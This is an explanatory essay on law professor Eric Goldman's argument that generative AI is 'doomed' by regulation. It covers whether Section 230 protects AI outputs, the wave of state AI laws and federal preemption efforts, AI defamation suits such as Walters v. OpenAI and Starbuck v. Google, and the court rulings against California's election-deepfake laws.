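# Eric Goldman on Section 230, generative AI and state AI laws

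## Who is Eric Goldman, and why does he say generative AI is doomed?

Eric Goldman is a law professor at Santa Clara University in California who has worked on internet law for about thirty years. He earned degrees in law and business at UCLA in 1994. He then practised in Silicon Valley, first at the firm Cooley Godward and later as general counsel of the review site Epinions. He taught at Marquette University Law School from 2002 to 2006 before moving to Santa Clara, where he became associate dean for research and a director of the High Tech Law Institute. In *About the Blogger*, he now gives his title as co-director of the Datta Center for High Tech Law. He analyses new court rulings, often scathingly, on his Technology & Marketing Law Blog. He is best known for defending Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that generally shields online services from liability for content provided by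 others. "I'm still a true believer," he says of the internet in Santa Clara Magazine's *The Internet's Last True Believer*.

Since 2024 he has extended the argument to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. He thinks lawmakers will ruin the technology because it arrived without the legal protections that the early internet had.

### Section 230, preemption and the First Amendment

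If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue that person, but Section 230 generally prevents a suit against Facebook. Before 1996, courts disagreed about whether a service that removed some posts took on more legal risk than one that removed nothing. Goldman calls this the moderator's dilemma. He told Santa Clara Magazine that Section 230 ended it for many kinds of content, so a service can moderate badly or not at all, "and the legal answer is the same."

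The statute has exceptions, including federal crimes and intellectual property, but its main limit is that it covers only other people's content. Anyone responsible, in whole or in part, for creating or developing a piece of content is an "information content provider" and is not protected for it. A chatbot generates its own sentences, so the model maker, meaning the company that builds or operates the system, may well count as a provider of that content and lose the protection.

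Under preemption, a federal law displaces a state law that conflicts with it. Section 230 preempts state laws that would make online services liable for their users' posts, so state legislators had little reason to pass any. Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication, but either way preemption requires an act of Congress. As Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains, a president cannot displace state law just by announcing a preference for a different policy.

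The First Amendment limits how state and federal governments can regulate speech. A law is content-based if it targets speech for its subject or message, as a ban on misleading videos of candidates would. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Most laws fail this test. Compelled speech, which includes required labels and reports, raises a similar problem, though courts are often more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about its product. Courts have not settled which test applies to AI disclosure laws, and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the choice can decide the case.

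Advocacy groups are more confident. FIRE, in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, calls compelled speech "generally anathema" to the First Amendment. TechFreedom, in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), argues that most current AI proposals are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. Both positions assume that AI output is somebody's protected speech, which Goldman treats as an open question.

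### The lecture

Goldman returned to Marquette on April 16, 2024, to give the Nies Lecture, an annual talk on intellectual property. The law school's magazine printed an edited version that autumn, and a Marquette law review published it in 2025. Goldman described the talk in a blog post, *Why Generative AI is Doomed*, as "contrarian" and as his first contribution to the academic literature on AI.

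In 2022 OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 and the chatbot ChatGPT, and millions of people saw for the first time what generative AI could do. Goldman (2024) begins *Generative AI Is Doomed* by comparing that moment with the arrival of the commercial internet around 1994. Both technologies were plainly important, but nobody could tell how people would end up using them. He argues that lawmakers in the 1990s admitted this uncertainty and mostly held back. Congress even wrote into Section 230 a policy of keeping the internet's market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation." Goldman thinks that if lawmakers had fixed their 1990s idea of the internet in law, much of what people later built on it could never have existed.

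Goldman argues that generative AI is getting the opposite treatment. He cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of the danger. In 2022, after years of work, its drafters had a near-final text that did not account for generative AI, and they had to scramble to add it. As evidence of what he calls a "regulatory tsunami," he cites the software industry's trade association, which counted over 400 AI bills proposed by state legislators in the first 38 days of 2024, six times as many as in the same period of 2023.

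Goldman offers several guesses about why generative AI has been received differently from the early internet, and he says they may all be true. Decades of films and novels about murderous machines taught the public to fear anything with "AI" in its name, whereas science fiction had barely imagined the internet. The public mood had also shifted from the optimism of the 1990s to a general anger at technology companies. Politics had grown more partisan, and because any publisher must favour some content over other content, each side can always find an anecdote of bias against it.

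His last hypothesis is that large incumbents will support regulation, because they can afford to comply and the expense hurts their smaller rivals more. The internet companies of the mid-1990s were small, but by the time Goldman spoke, OpenAI had already raised more than $13 billion, and Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Amazon were also spending heavily. He sees OpenAI's public calls for regulation as an example of this strategy. He also predicts that the large companies may agree to pay copyright owners for training material even where the law does not require it, since licensing fees would also keep newcomers out.

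Goldman's legal argument depends on a fifth difference. The internet had legal protection from Section 230 and from a 1997 Supreme Court decision that gave online speech the fullest First Amendment protection. Congress has passed no equivalent of Section 230 for generative AI, and Goldman "wouldn't bet on" today's Court being as generous as the Court of 1997. He doubts it partly because it is unclear whether the model maker, the user, both or nobody makes an output. Until courts settle that question, he says, regulators will tend to act as if the First Amendment did not apply.

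Without legal shields, Goldman expects three kinds of bad laws. Ignorant laws would come from legislators who misunderstand the technology or are responding to a moral panic. Censorial laws would push outputs toward the story that officials prefer. Partisan laws, which are a kind of censorship, would extend the fights over vaccines, abortion and transgender issues to what chatbots may say. Even if each law were tolerable, having so many would do damage, because each of the fifty states would write its own rules.

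Goldman concludes that the tsunami of regulation will overwhelm generative AI's development and "possibly wipe it out entirely." If an industry survives, it will probably consist of a few large companies that can afford the lawyers. He expects their power to invite more regulation, which will raise costs and drive out more companies. He also expects the laws to harm ordinary search and recommendation algorithms, because legislators struggle to define generative AI in a way that excludes them.

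Goldman offered almost no remedy, telling his audience, "I have no good ideas." Congress could in theory enact an immunity modelled on Section 230, but he dismissed the idea that regulators would take any step to shield generative AI as "ivory-tower fantasy." His one practical suggestion was to stop calling it AI. In the abstract of the law review version, *Generative AI is Doomed* (Goldman, 2025), he is milder than in the title. He writes that the legal response will "limit or even negate" the technology's benefits and that society needs a new approach quickly.

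The analogy with the internet can also support the opposite conclusion. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, a witness called Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry before anyone has worked out how. The witness argued that Congress passed it for an industry in its infancy, and that by the time the consequences were visible, they were almost impossible to correct. Goldman agrees that early laws are hard to change, but he and the witness disagree about whether the 1990s turned out well. In his lecture, Goldman mostly assumes that they did.

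### What the states did next

Goldman was right about the volume of lawmaking. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that 45 states considered nearly 700 AI bills in 2024 and that about a fifth became law. More than 1,000 bills followed in 2025. By March 20, 2026, legislators in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced over 800 more, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

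Enacted laws are a better measure than bills. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 159 new state AI laws in 2025 and 109 in 2026 by July 1, excluding 28 laws on data centers. That was slightly fewer than the 121 that states had passed by the same date in 2025. The July figure also excludes California's main batch. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe a long list of bills that the legislature sent to Governor Gavin Newsom at the end of its session. By mid-September he had signed several, on chatbots and independent audits. He had until September 30 to decide on the rest, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

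But the lecture relies heavily on the figure of 400 bills, which is a real weakness because the number of bills is a poor measure of how much they restrict. According to Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless: many set up study committees or punished people who distribute AI-generated child pornography.

The laws that states did enact in 2026 look too narrow to be called a tsunami. Brennen found that companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company, drew the most activity, with over 100 bills and 14 laws. Most of these laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human, and measures against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. At least six other laws restrict how health insurers use AI. Broad laws against discrimination by algorithms almost disappeared from the agenda, and Colorado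 cut back the one it had passed in 2024. California and New York passed safety laws for the most advanced models in 2025, and by July 2026 only Illinois was about to follow. Model makers may find these laws costly, but none of them comes close to outlawing a general-purpose chatbot.

Partisan laws did not dominate either. In 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar. The parties did split over how strictly to verify ages and how much control to give parents. Support from both parties doesn't answer Goldman's charge of censorship, because a law with such support can still violate the First Amendment.

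Generative AI use and revenue have grown enormously since April 2024, through more than two and a half years of busy state lawmaking, so the strong form of Goldman's prediction has failed so far. He could answer with a point he has already made, that when regulators step in early "we'll never know what could have been." That may be true, but it means no amount of growth could count against his prediction, and a forecast of possible extinction should be easier to test.

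### A few large companies

A handful of very rich companies build the most capable models, so the weaker prediction, an industry of giants, looks more accurate. But regulation cannot have caused this concentration, though it could still deepen it, because the concentration came before most of the state laws. Goldman's own figures for OpenAI show that it was already rich in 2024. Before most of those laws existed, he also compared the business to polo, the "Sport of Kings", because building the models cost so much that only royalty could afford to play.

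The causal half of Goldman's claim is plausible but so far unproved. Proving it would take examples of small companies that closed, or never opened, because of compliance costs. Supporters of federal preemption tend to offer forecasts instead. For example, the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* predicts that hasty and inconsistent state laws will leave fewer firms offering fewer products. The safety laws in California and New York are unlikely to show the effect, since they cover developers of the most advanced models and few small firms build those. The companion-chatbot laws are more likely to show it, because a small company can run such a product on somebody else's model.

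His account of how incumbents behave has partly held up. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026, notes that Anthropic, one of the largest model makers, wants any federal preemption "construed narrowly", with doubts resolved in favour of the states. That position is equally consistent with an incumbent being comfortable with regulation and a company being sincerely worried about safety. By contrast, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado to stop its AI law.

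### Washington against the states

Goldman did not foresee how hard federal politicians would try to restrain the states. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium meant to stop states and cities from enforcing their AI laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explain that it was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025 by 99 votes to 1, which Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads as a clear rejection. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, describes how Republicans tried in November to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which also failed.

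President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to assume that states would keep legislating and enforcing. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026. The Commerce Department and the Federal Trade Commission missed their March deadlines, and by late June neither had produced the documents Trump had asked for.

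The task force got one quick result. xAI sued Colorado on April 9. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Within days, a court issued an order blocking enforcement. But Jung points out in his piece for the Washington Legal Foundation that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time, and that in Colorado the government could rely on a private plaintiff. The Colorado law dealt with discrimination by algorithms, so the win did little to settle what a chatbot may say.

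The order's main legal theory is that a patchwork of state laws burdens interstate commerce too heavily. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, however, courts have moved away from this view of the internet because companies can now detect where a user is and adjust the product state by state. That is a good answer to the constitutional claim, but a weaker one to Goldman's economic point that adjusting a product for fifty states costs money, which is harder on small companies.

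Federal pressure may still have had some effect. Brennen counted 29 states with new AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 a year before, and saw legislators shift toward child safety and data centers, which Trump's order had marked as acceptable. He is cautious about attributing these changes to federal pressure, because both subjects were popular anyway and ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

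Recent drafts in Congress would preempt less state law and require more of AI companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override state laws for only three years. Jung adds that it would override only laws on developing models, leaving states free to regulate their use. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that these were two of dozens of AI bills in both chambers.

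Taken literally, Goldman's claim that it was a fantasy to expect an official shield proved wrong within two years, when a president ordered his government to protect AI companies from state law. But Goldman cared most about an immunity passed by Congress, and he has been right so far that none would come. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would not provide one, because it leaves general state law in place, and a person defamed by a chatbot sues under that law.

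Goldman does not seem to have revisited the prediction at any length, or to have published a view on the moratorium or the executive order. He has kept writing about the cases. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* covers an early suit over a hallucination, a false statement that a system presents as fact. OpenAI won, so a model maker can evidently survive some lawsuits without a special immunity.

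By 2026 Goldman was more worried that the internet itself was losing Section 230's protection. That April the highest court of Massachusetts let the state sue Meta over features of Instagram such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The judges held that Section 230 blocks a claim only if the harm comes from the substance of what users posted, and the state was complaining about how Instagram presented it. Goldman (2026), in his blog's *Internet History Archives*, answered that choosing what to publish and how to present it are one editorial decision, as when a newspaper chooses a story and puts it on the front page or an inside page. If other courts adopt the distinction, he wrote, "Section 230 is dead", because every plaintiff will claim to be suing over the presentation.

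## Does Section 230 protect what a generative AI system produces?

Section 230's main protection is one sentence, subsection (c)(1). To rely on it, a company must show that it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", that the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that the information came from "another information content provider". Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, takes these elements in roughly that order. A chatbot that millions of people reach through a website is an interactive computer service. A defamation suit treats the chatbot's maker as a publisher almost by definition, because defamation requires publication. The remaining element is whether the information came from "another" provider, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) treats that word as the key to the dispute over AI outputs.

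Section 230 is easy to apply to sites that host AI content. If a user makes a fake video with one company's tool and posts it on another company's site, the site can use Section 230 as it would for any other post. In 2025, a federal judge relied on the statute in this way when ruling against AB 2655, a California law on election deepfakes. Section 230 is harder to apply in a suit against the company whose system made the video.

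In such cases, courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, illustrated this test in its 2008 Roommates.com decision. A site that corrects the spelling in a user's post keeps its protection, but it loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting, because the edit creates the libel. A chatbot that makes up an accusation of theft contributes more to the libel than that edit does.

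### Who is responsible for an output?

In his 2024 lecture, Goldman listed four possible answers and did not choose among them. The model maker might be publishing to the user, as a newspaper publishes to its readers, and would then have a publisher's ordinary liability and First Amendment rights. The user might be responsible, because the model only carries out instructions. The two might be co-creators, "a hybrid status without clear legal precedent". Or neither might be responsible, as if the text had no author.

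He was discussing liability and free speech in general, but each answer has a consequence for Section 230. If the model maker is publishing its own words, the defence fails because no one else provided the content. If the user alone is responsible, the defence works. If the model maker and user create the content together, the defence probably fails, since the statute denies protection to anyone responsible for content even "in part". If there is no author, the defence would fail because it requires some other person or entity to have provided the content, but a plaintiff would also struggle to name a speaker to sue.

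The more firmly a model maker says that outputs are its own speech, the harder it is to claim Section 230 protection by arguing that somebody else provided them. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over her son's death, and the company relied on the First Amendment.

Goldman sees some room for putting responsibility on users, because they can check and fix an output before sharing it. This works well for a job applicant who uses AI to write a cover letter, but less well for someone who has never used the chatbot and learns that its answers to strangers describe him as a criminal.

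### Covered, uncertain, or in need of a new law

Goldman considers it an open question whether Section 230 covers what generative AI produces. He calls the authorship of outputs "unresolved" and "hotly debated". Although he is well known for defending Section 230, he does not claim that it protects ChatGPT. His prediction that generative AI is doomed depends partly on the fear that Section 230 won't protect it. He thinks a new immunity from Congress would help, but he does not expect one and has not campaigned for it.

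Jess Miers, a former student of Goldman's, does argue that the statute should apply. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), she reasons that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, so a third party's input drives the output. She was answering the technology policy scholar Matt Perault, who had argued that ChatGPT co-creates its outputs and so counts as an information content provider. Former Representative Chris Cox and Senator Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, also think that it does not cover generative AI. However, courts interpret the text that Congress passed and give little weight to what legislators say about it decades later.

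Derek Bambauer and Mihai Surdeanu take a position closer to Miers's in *Authorbots* (2023). They argue that Section 230 will protect the developers and hosts of generative AI systems in many cases, and that users may face more legal risk than they realise. They also warn that the legal analysis is complicated, which makes cases expensive for defendants even when they win.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, proposes a compromise. EFF (2026) says that Section 230 applies when an AI system aggregates existing information, as a search engine does, even if the information is defamatory, but not when the system fabricates something harmful, because the company has then created it. EFF admits that many outputs fall between the two, and would leave those to the courts because a good statute would be hard to write. Others want a statute. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects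 Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes one commentator who expects that "we'll eventually need a new kind of immunity".

EFF's line seems to fit the material contribution test best. The best argument against it is that a language model only rearranges text that other people wrote, so nothing it produces is new. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and nobody thinks this excuses them from libel.

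### Two suits over scam ads

Suppose a scammer types a false sentence, "Our members earn 30% a week," into Meta's advertising tool. The tool keeps it and adds, "Thousands of retirees have already doubled their savings." The scammer provided the first sentence, and if Meta had only displayed it, Section 230 would normally protect Meta. But Meta's software wrote the second sentence. The scammer wanted a line like that and is responsible for it too, but a piece of content can have more than one provider.

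Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in Northern California, reasoned similarly in Bouck v. Meta on March 24, 2026. The plaintiffs had lost money in a pump-and-dump, in which scammers talk up a cheap stock, wait for victims to buy it and then sell their own shares. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had generated some of the text and images in the ads. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written the text without the scammers' inspiration, but he wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta." He was ruling only on the allegations, and he left open the factual question of whether Meta's contribution was material.

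He also relied on Forrest v. Meta, a suit by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest over scam ads. The judge accepted that optimising an ad's appearance to attract clicks could be enough to lose Section 230 protection. On that theory, Meta might be liable even for the sentence about 30% if its tool had restyled the ad around it. The theory is harder to defend than the one in Bouck, because a more attractive layout doesn't make a true statement false.

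On the same day, Seeborg dismissed Suddeth v. Meta, a suit over the same kind of scam. The scammers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses to fake endorsements, and the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg held that tools for spreading an ad are neutral about its content, and that the scammers alone had chosen to lie. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, stresses that these plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta co-created the ads. The two cases came out differently because the plaintiffs alleged different things, and lawyers in the next such case will surely look for generative AI in the advertising tools.

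Goldman analysed both cases in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. He writes that Bouck can be read to mean that Section 230 covers output that repeats existing material word for word but not output that contains something new. He doesn't say whether he thinks that is correct. He objects more strongly to how Seeborg dealt with Meta's knowledge of the fraud. Seeborg thought that even a cursory look would have aroused suspicion, and he dismissed Meta's answer that software had done the review. Goldman thinks the question of when a machine "knows" something is crucial for the digital age and deserved a more careful answer.

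On June 11 Seeborg dismissed the Bouck case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 federal law that blocks certain class actions brought under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. The plaintiffs had gotten past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write the false ads, but that argument made the case about Meta's own false statements to investors, which is what the 1998 law blocks. Another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. Goldman uses the term "Ninth Circuit switcheroo" for this pattern, in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 ruins the rest of the case. He doubts that the plaintiffs will try again under federal securities law, because such claims are so hard to plead.

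But the 1998 law helped Meta only because the fraud involved securities, and it would not help if a scammer used the same tool to sell fake medicine.

### Goldman's complaint about the courts

The ruling in Bouck at least depended on words that Meta's system had written. Goldman is more troubled by rulings that get around Section 230 when every word came from users, above all the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's April 2026 decision on Instagram, *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Massachusetts argued that Instagram's features kept children on the app whatever they were watching. The judges therefore found the claim "indifferent as to the content published", which put it outside Section 230.

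Goldman (2026), in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, accuses the judges of working backwards from the outcome they wanted. He notes that they analysed the word "publisher" at length but ignored "speaker", which comes two words later in the statute. He also asks what users are supposed to be addicted to, if not the content. He lists other ways around the statute that courts have accepted, such as calling a feature a defective design, and compares the result to Swiss cheese with holes so large that it falls apart. In May he criticised the Ninth Circuit in two posts, *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230* and *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*.

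EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Recognizes Section 230 Is No Bar* (2026) takes the opposite view. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the state, sees the ruling as a step toward holding companies accountable when they knowingly or recklessly harm users for profit.

Goldman is right that the line between content and presentation will be hard to draw, but he goes too far in saying that plaintiffs can always plead a claim about content as one about presentation. The Suddeth plaintiffs sued over amplification, which is a kind of presentation, and lost because the lies in the ads had caused the harm. They would probably also lose under the Massachusetts test, which lets plaintiffs avoid Section 230 only when they can show a harm that doesn't depend on what any particular post says.

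### Why early dismissal matters

Goldman cares about how quickly Section 230 ends a lawsuit as well as who wins. In *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (2019), he argued that the statute gives defendants procedural advantages that the Constitution doesn't, above all early dismissal. A judge can often apply it from the complaint alone, before the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. A company that wins on another ground two years later still has to pay its lawyers for those two years. The sums at stake also encourage defendants to settle. After a Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman $3 million against Meta and YouTube in March 2026, Goldman pointed out that thousands of similar claims were pending.

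On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made early victories under Section 230 less secure by ruling that a defendant has no right to appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects that defence. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta was fighting thousands of suits over addictive design. The trial judge had let many of the claims go forward despite Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's immediate appeal. Some defendants, mostly government officials, can appeal as soon as a judge denies them immunity from suit, because that immunity is a right not to stand trial and a trial would destroy it. The court held that Section 230 is only a defence to liability, which a higher court can still vindicate after the trial. The judges reasoned that Congress says so explicitly when it wants to spare someone a trial, and that Section 230 contains no such language.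 The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

Trial judges can still grant companies early dismissal, but in the Ninth Circuit companies no longer have the right to appeal a refusal before trial. They can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, but when Meta did so over an earlier order, the judge said no.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) complains that the court disregarded its own earlier descriptions of Section 230 as an immunity from suit. EFF worries most about smaller services, which can least afford the delay. EPIC defends the ruling, arguing that separate appeals at every stage would make cases longer and more expensive. That is a fair point, since delay also costs plaintiffs money, and they usually have less than Meta does. Goldman does not seem to have published a comment on the decision.

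The ruling may hurt model makers more than social networks. Whether a system materially contributed to an output can be a question of fact, as it was in Bouck, and judges usually let a case continue when they find such a question.

### Defamation without Section 230

Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025, is so far the main test of a model maker's other defences. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied, falsely, that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious at once and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was a hallucination, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

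Walters lost on three grounds, none of which was Section 230. First, the court held that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that it might. Second, Walters failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. As a public figure, he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He could not prove even negligence, and he never rebutted OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts against hallucinations industry-leading. Third, he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and the court found no basis for any other kind.

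Goldman called the suit "terrible" and thought so weak a case could teach very little, though he found a few hints in it. The court rejected the idea that a company is automatically liable because its model hallucinates. If warnings are enough to defeat a claim, he wrote, this whole type of lawsuit is pointless. But he was uneasy about the court's use of industry standards to judge negligence. OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the standard, so it will nearly always meet it, while a smaller company without its resources may not. Defining the industry and its standards would also require expensive evidence.

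This is a more specific and more convincing version of his argument that legal costs favour large companies. But the Georgia court asked what a reasonable publisher "in OpenAI's position" would do, so a later court could expect less of a small firm.

Walters settled little, as the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google soon showed. Starbuck complains of 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including claims that he had committed sexual assault and had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of them was true. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, distinguished Walters because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, while she had to assume Starbuck's allegations were true. Google's disclaimers did not help it at this stage because she could not tell which warnings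 users had seen.

Google did not rely on Section 230 in the motion. It argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damages, actual malice or publication to anyone else, and it assumed for the sake of argument that an AI output can be defamatory. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and another law professor, Jane Bambauer, discuss why Section 230 does not protect content that an AI generates.

Starbuck bases part of his case for actual malice on the chatbot's own output, which allegedly included a statement that Google had deliberately biased it against people whose politics its executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, examines this theory, which Adams called "sensational" but would not rule out before seeing any evidence. The theory is weak because a system that invents criminal records can also invent a confession. Starbuck has a better argument based on two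 letters he sent to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the outputs he is suing over. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the people responsible ignored them, he may be able to show that Google knew the statements were false.

Goldman does not seem to have commented on the Starbuck ruling, but the ruling supports his warning not to read much into Walters. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois also let part of a similar case go forward. The author James Keene says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He alleges in his complaint that the Wikipedia article did not contain this claim. If he is right, Google's system did not aggregate a falsehood that someone else had published, and on EFF's reading Section 230 would not apply. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation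 Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that the false summaries had continued into late September.

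## Why does he think state laws on deepfakes and AI disclosure are unconstitutional?

A defamation suit like Keene's comes after a falsehood has spread. In 2024 California tried to act earlier against election deepfakes, which are digitally made or altered recordings of things that never happened. On September 17 Governor Newsom signed AB 2839, aimed at people who distribute such recordings, and AB 2655, aimed at the platforms that host them.

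AB 2839 covered audio or video that a reasonable person would mistake for authentic. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, the law banned fakes of candidates or elected officials that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also banned fakes of election officials, ballots or voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages, not only the politician it showed. Satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer in a state-prescribed format.

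AB 2655 required large platforms to let Californians report election deepfakes. Platforms had 36 hours to respond to the person who made a report and 72 hours to remove or label the deepfake, and candidates and elected officials could sue platforms that failed to comply. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, describes these duties in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for a video site and a satire site that challenged the law. Rumble, the video site, receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and has people review it.

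The first plaintiff was Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign video, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it, it drew more than 100 million views, and Newsom said such a video should be illegal. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to his lawyers' case page, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

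### Goldman's objections

On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked all of AB 2839 except a rule on disclosures in audio-only recordings. Goldman welcomed the ruling in *Court Enjoins California’s Anti-“Political Deepfakes” Law (AB 2839) Because It’s Unconstitutional Censorship*, and much of his criticism of the law repeats the judge's reasoning. The law could reach "almost any digitally altered content", including content that didn't harm anyone's reputation, and its key terms were subjective. The required disclaimer was compelled speech, and it would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video. Mendez suggested that a labelling rule on its own might survive, which Goldman reports without saying whether he agrees.

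Goldman himself placed more emphasis on partisan enforcement. He thinks politicians will use any law against political misinformation to attack their opponents, and Newsom had already singled out a video mocking his own party's candidate. Goldman also doubts that such laws address the real problem. He is "sickened" by how much voters want this material, but argues that restricting the supply does nothing to reduce that demand.

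Goldman argued that AB 2655 conflicts with Section 230, an issue the judge had not yet considered. AB 2655 let courts order platforms to act but not award damages, so California could hope to argue that it imposed no real liability. Goldman replied that Section 230 protects services from "ANY remedies based on third-party content."

### What the court decided

In August 2025 Mendez came to the same conclusion. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) declares that Section 230 preempts the law wherever the state applies it to a provider of an interactive computer service. He reasoned that removing posts, labelling them and reviewing complaints are part of publishing, so a law that punishes a platform for failing to do these things treats it as the publisher of its users' words. He also relied on a lesser-known part of Section 230, which protects services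 that give users tools for restricting content. Because he could decide the case on the statute, he did not rule on the First Amendment question.

The legislature passed the bill despite warnings from its own committees. Alliance Defending Freedom quotes reports in which committees in both chambers predicted a Section 230 challenge and doubted that the bill would satisfy the First Amendment. In his lecture, Goldman expected many bad AI laws to come from ignorance, but these legislators knew the objections.

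On August 29 Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He accepted that California has a compelling interest in fair elections, but the law failed strict scrutiny because the state had less restrictive ways to protect them, such as fact-checking and replies from other speakers. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, since it punished only fakes that hurt a candidate and not those that helped one. California compared it to a fraud law, but fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was injured. Mendez also found the law too vague, partly because the state could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it. Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, sarcastically thanked the legislature for "yet another censorship law".

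The court therefore accepted Goldman's main objections, although the judge had raised the ones about breadth and labels before Goldman did. The AB 2839 injunction protects only the plaintiffs: Kohls, the satire site the Babylon Bee and a commentator named Kelly Chang Rickert. The AB 2655 injunction protects only X and Rumble. California has promised not to enforce AB 2655 against any other online service either, but the promise ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment.

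California appealed on September 19, 2025. The March 2026 answering brief covers AB 2655, and according to Alliance Defending Freedom, the state disputes only whether the law treats platforms as publishers. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled. In other cases, it has let plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design, but that would be hard here because AB 2655 regulates how platforms handle particular posts.

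### Is a ban on knowing deception different?

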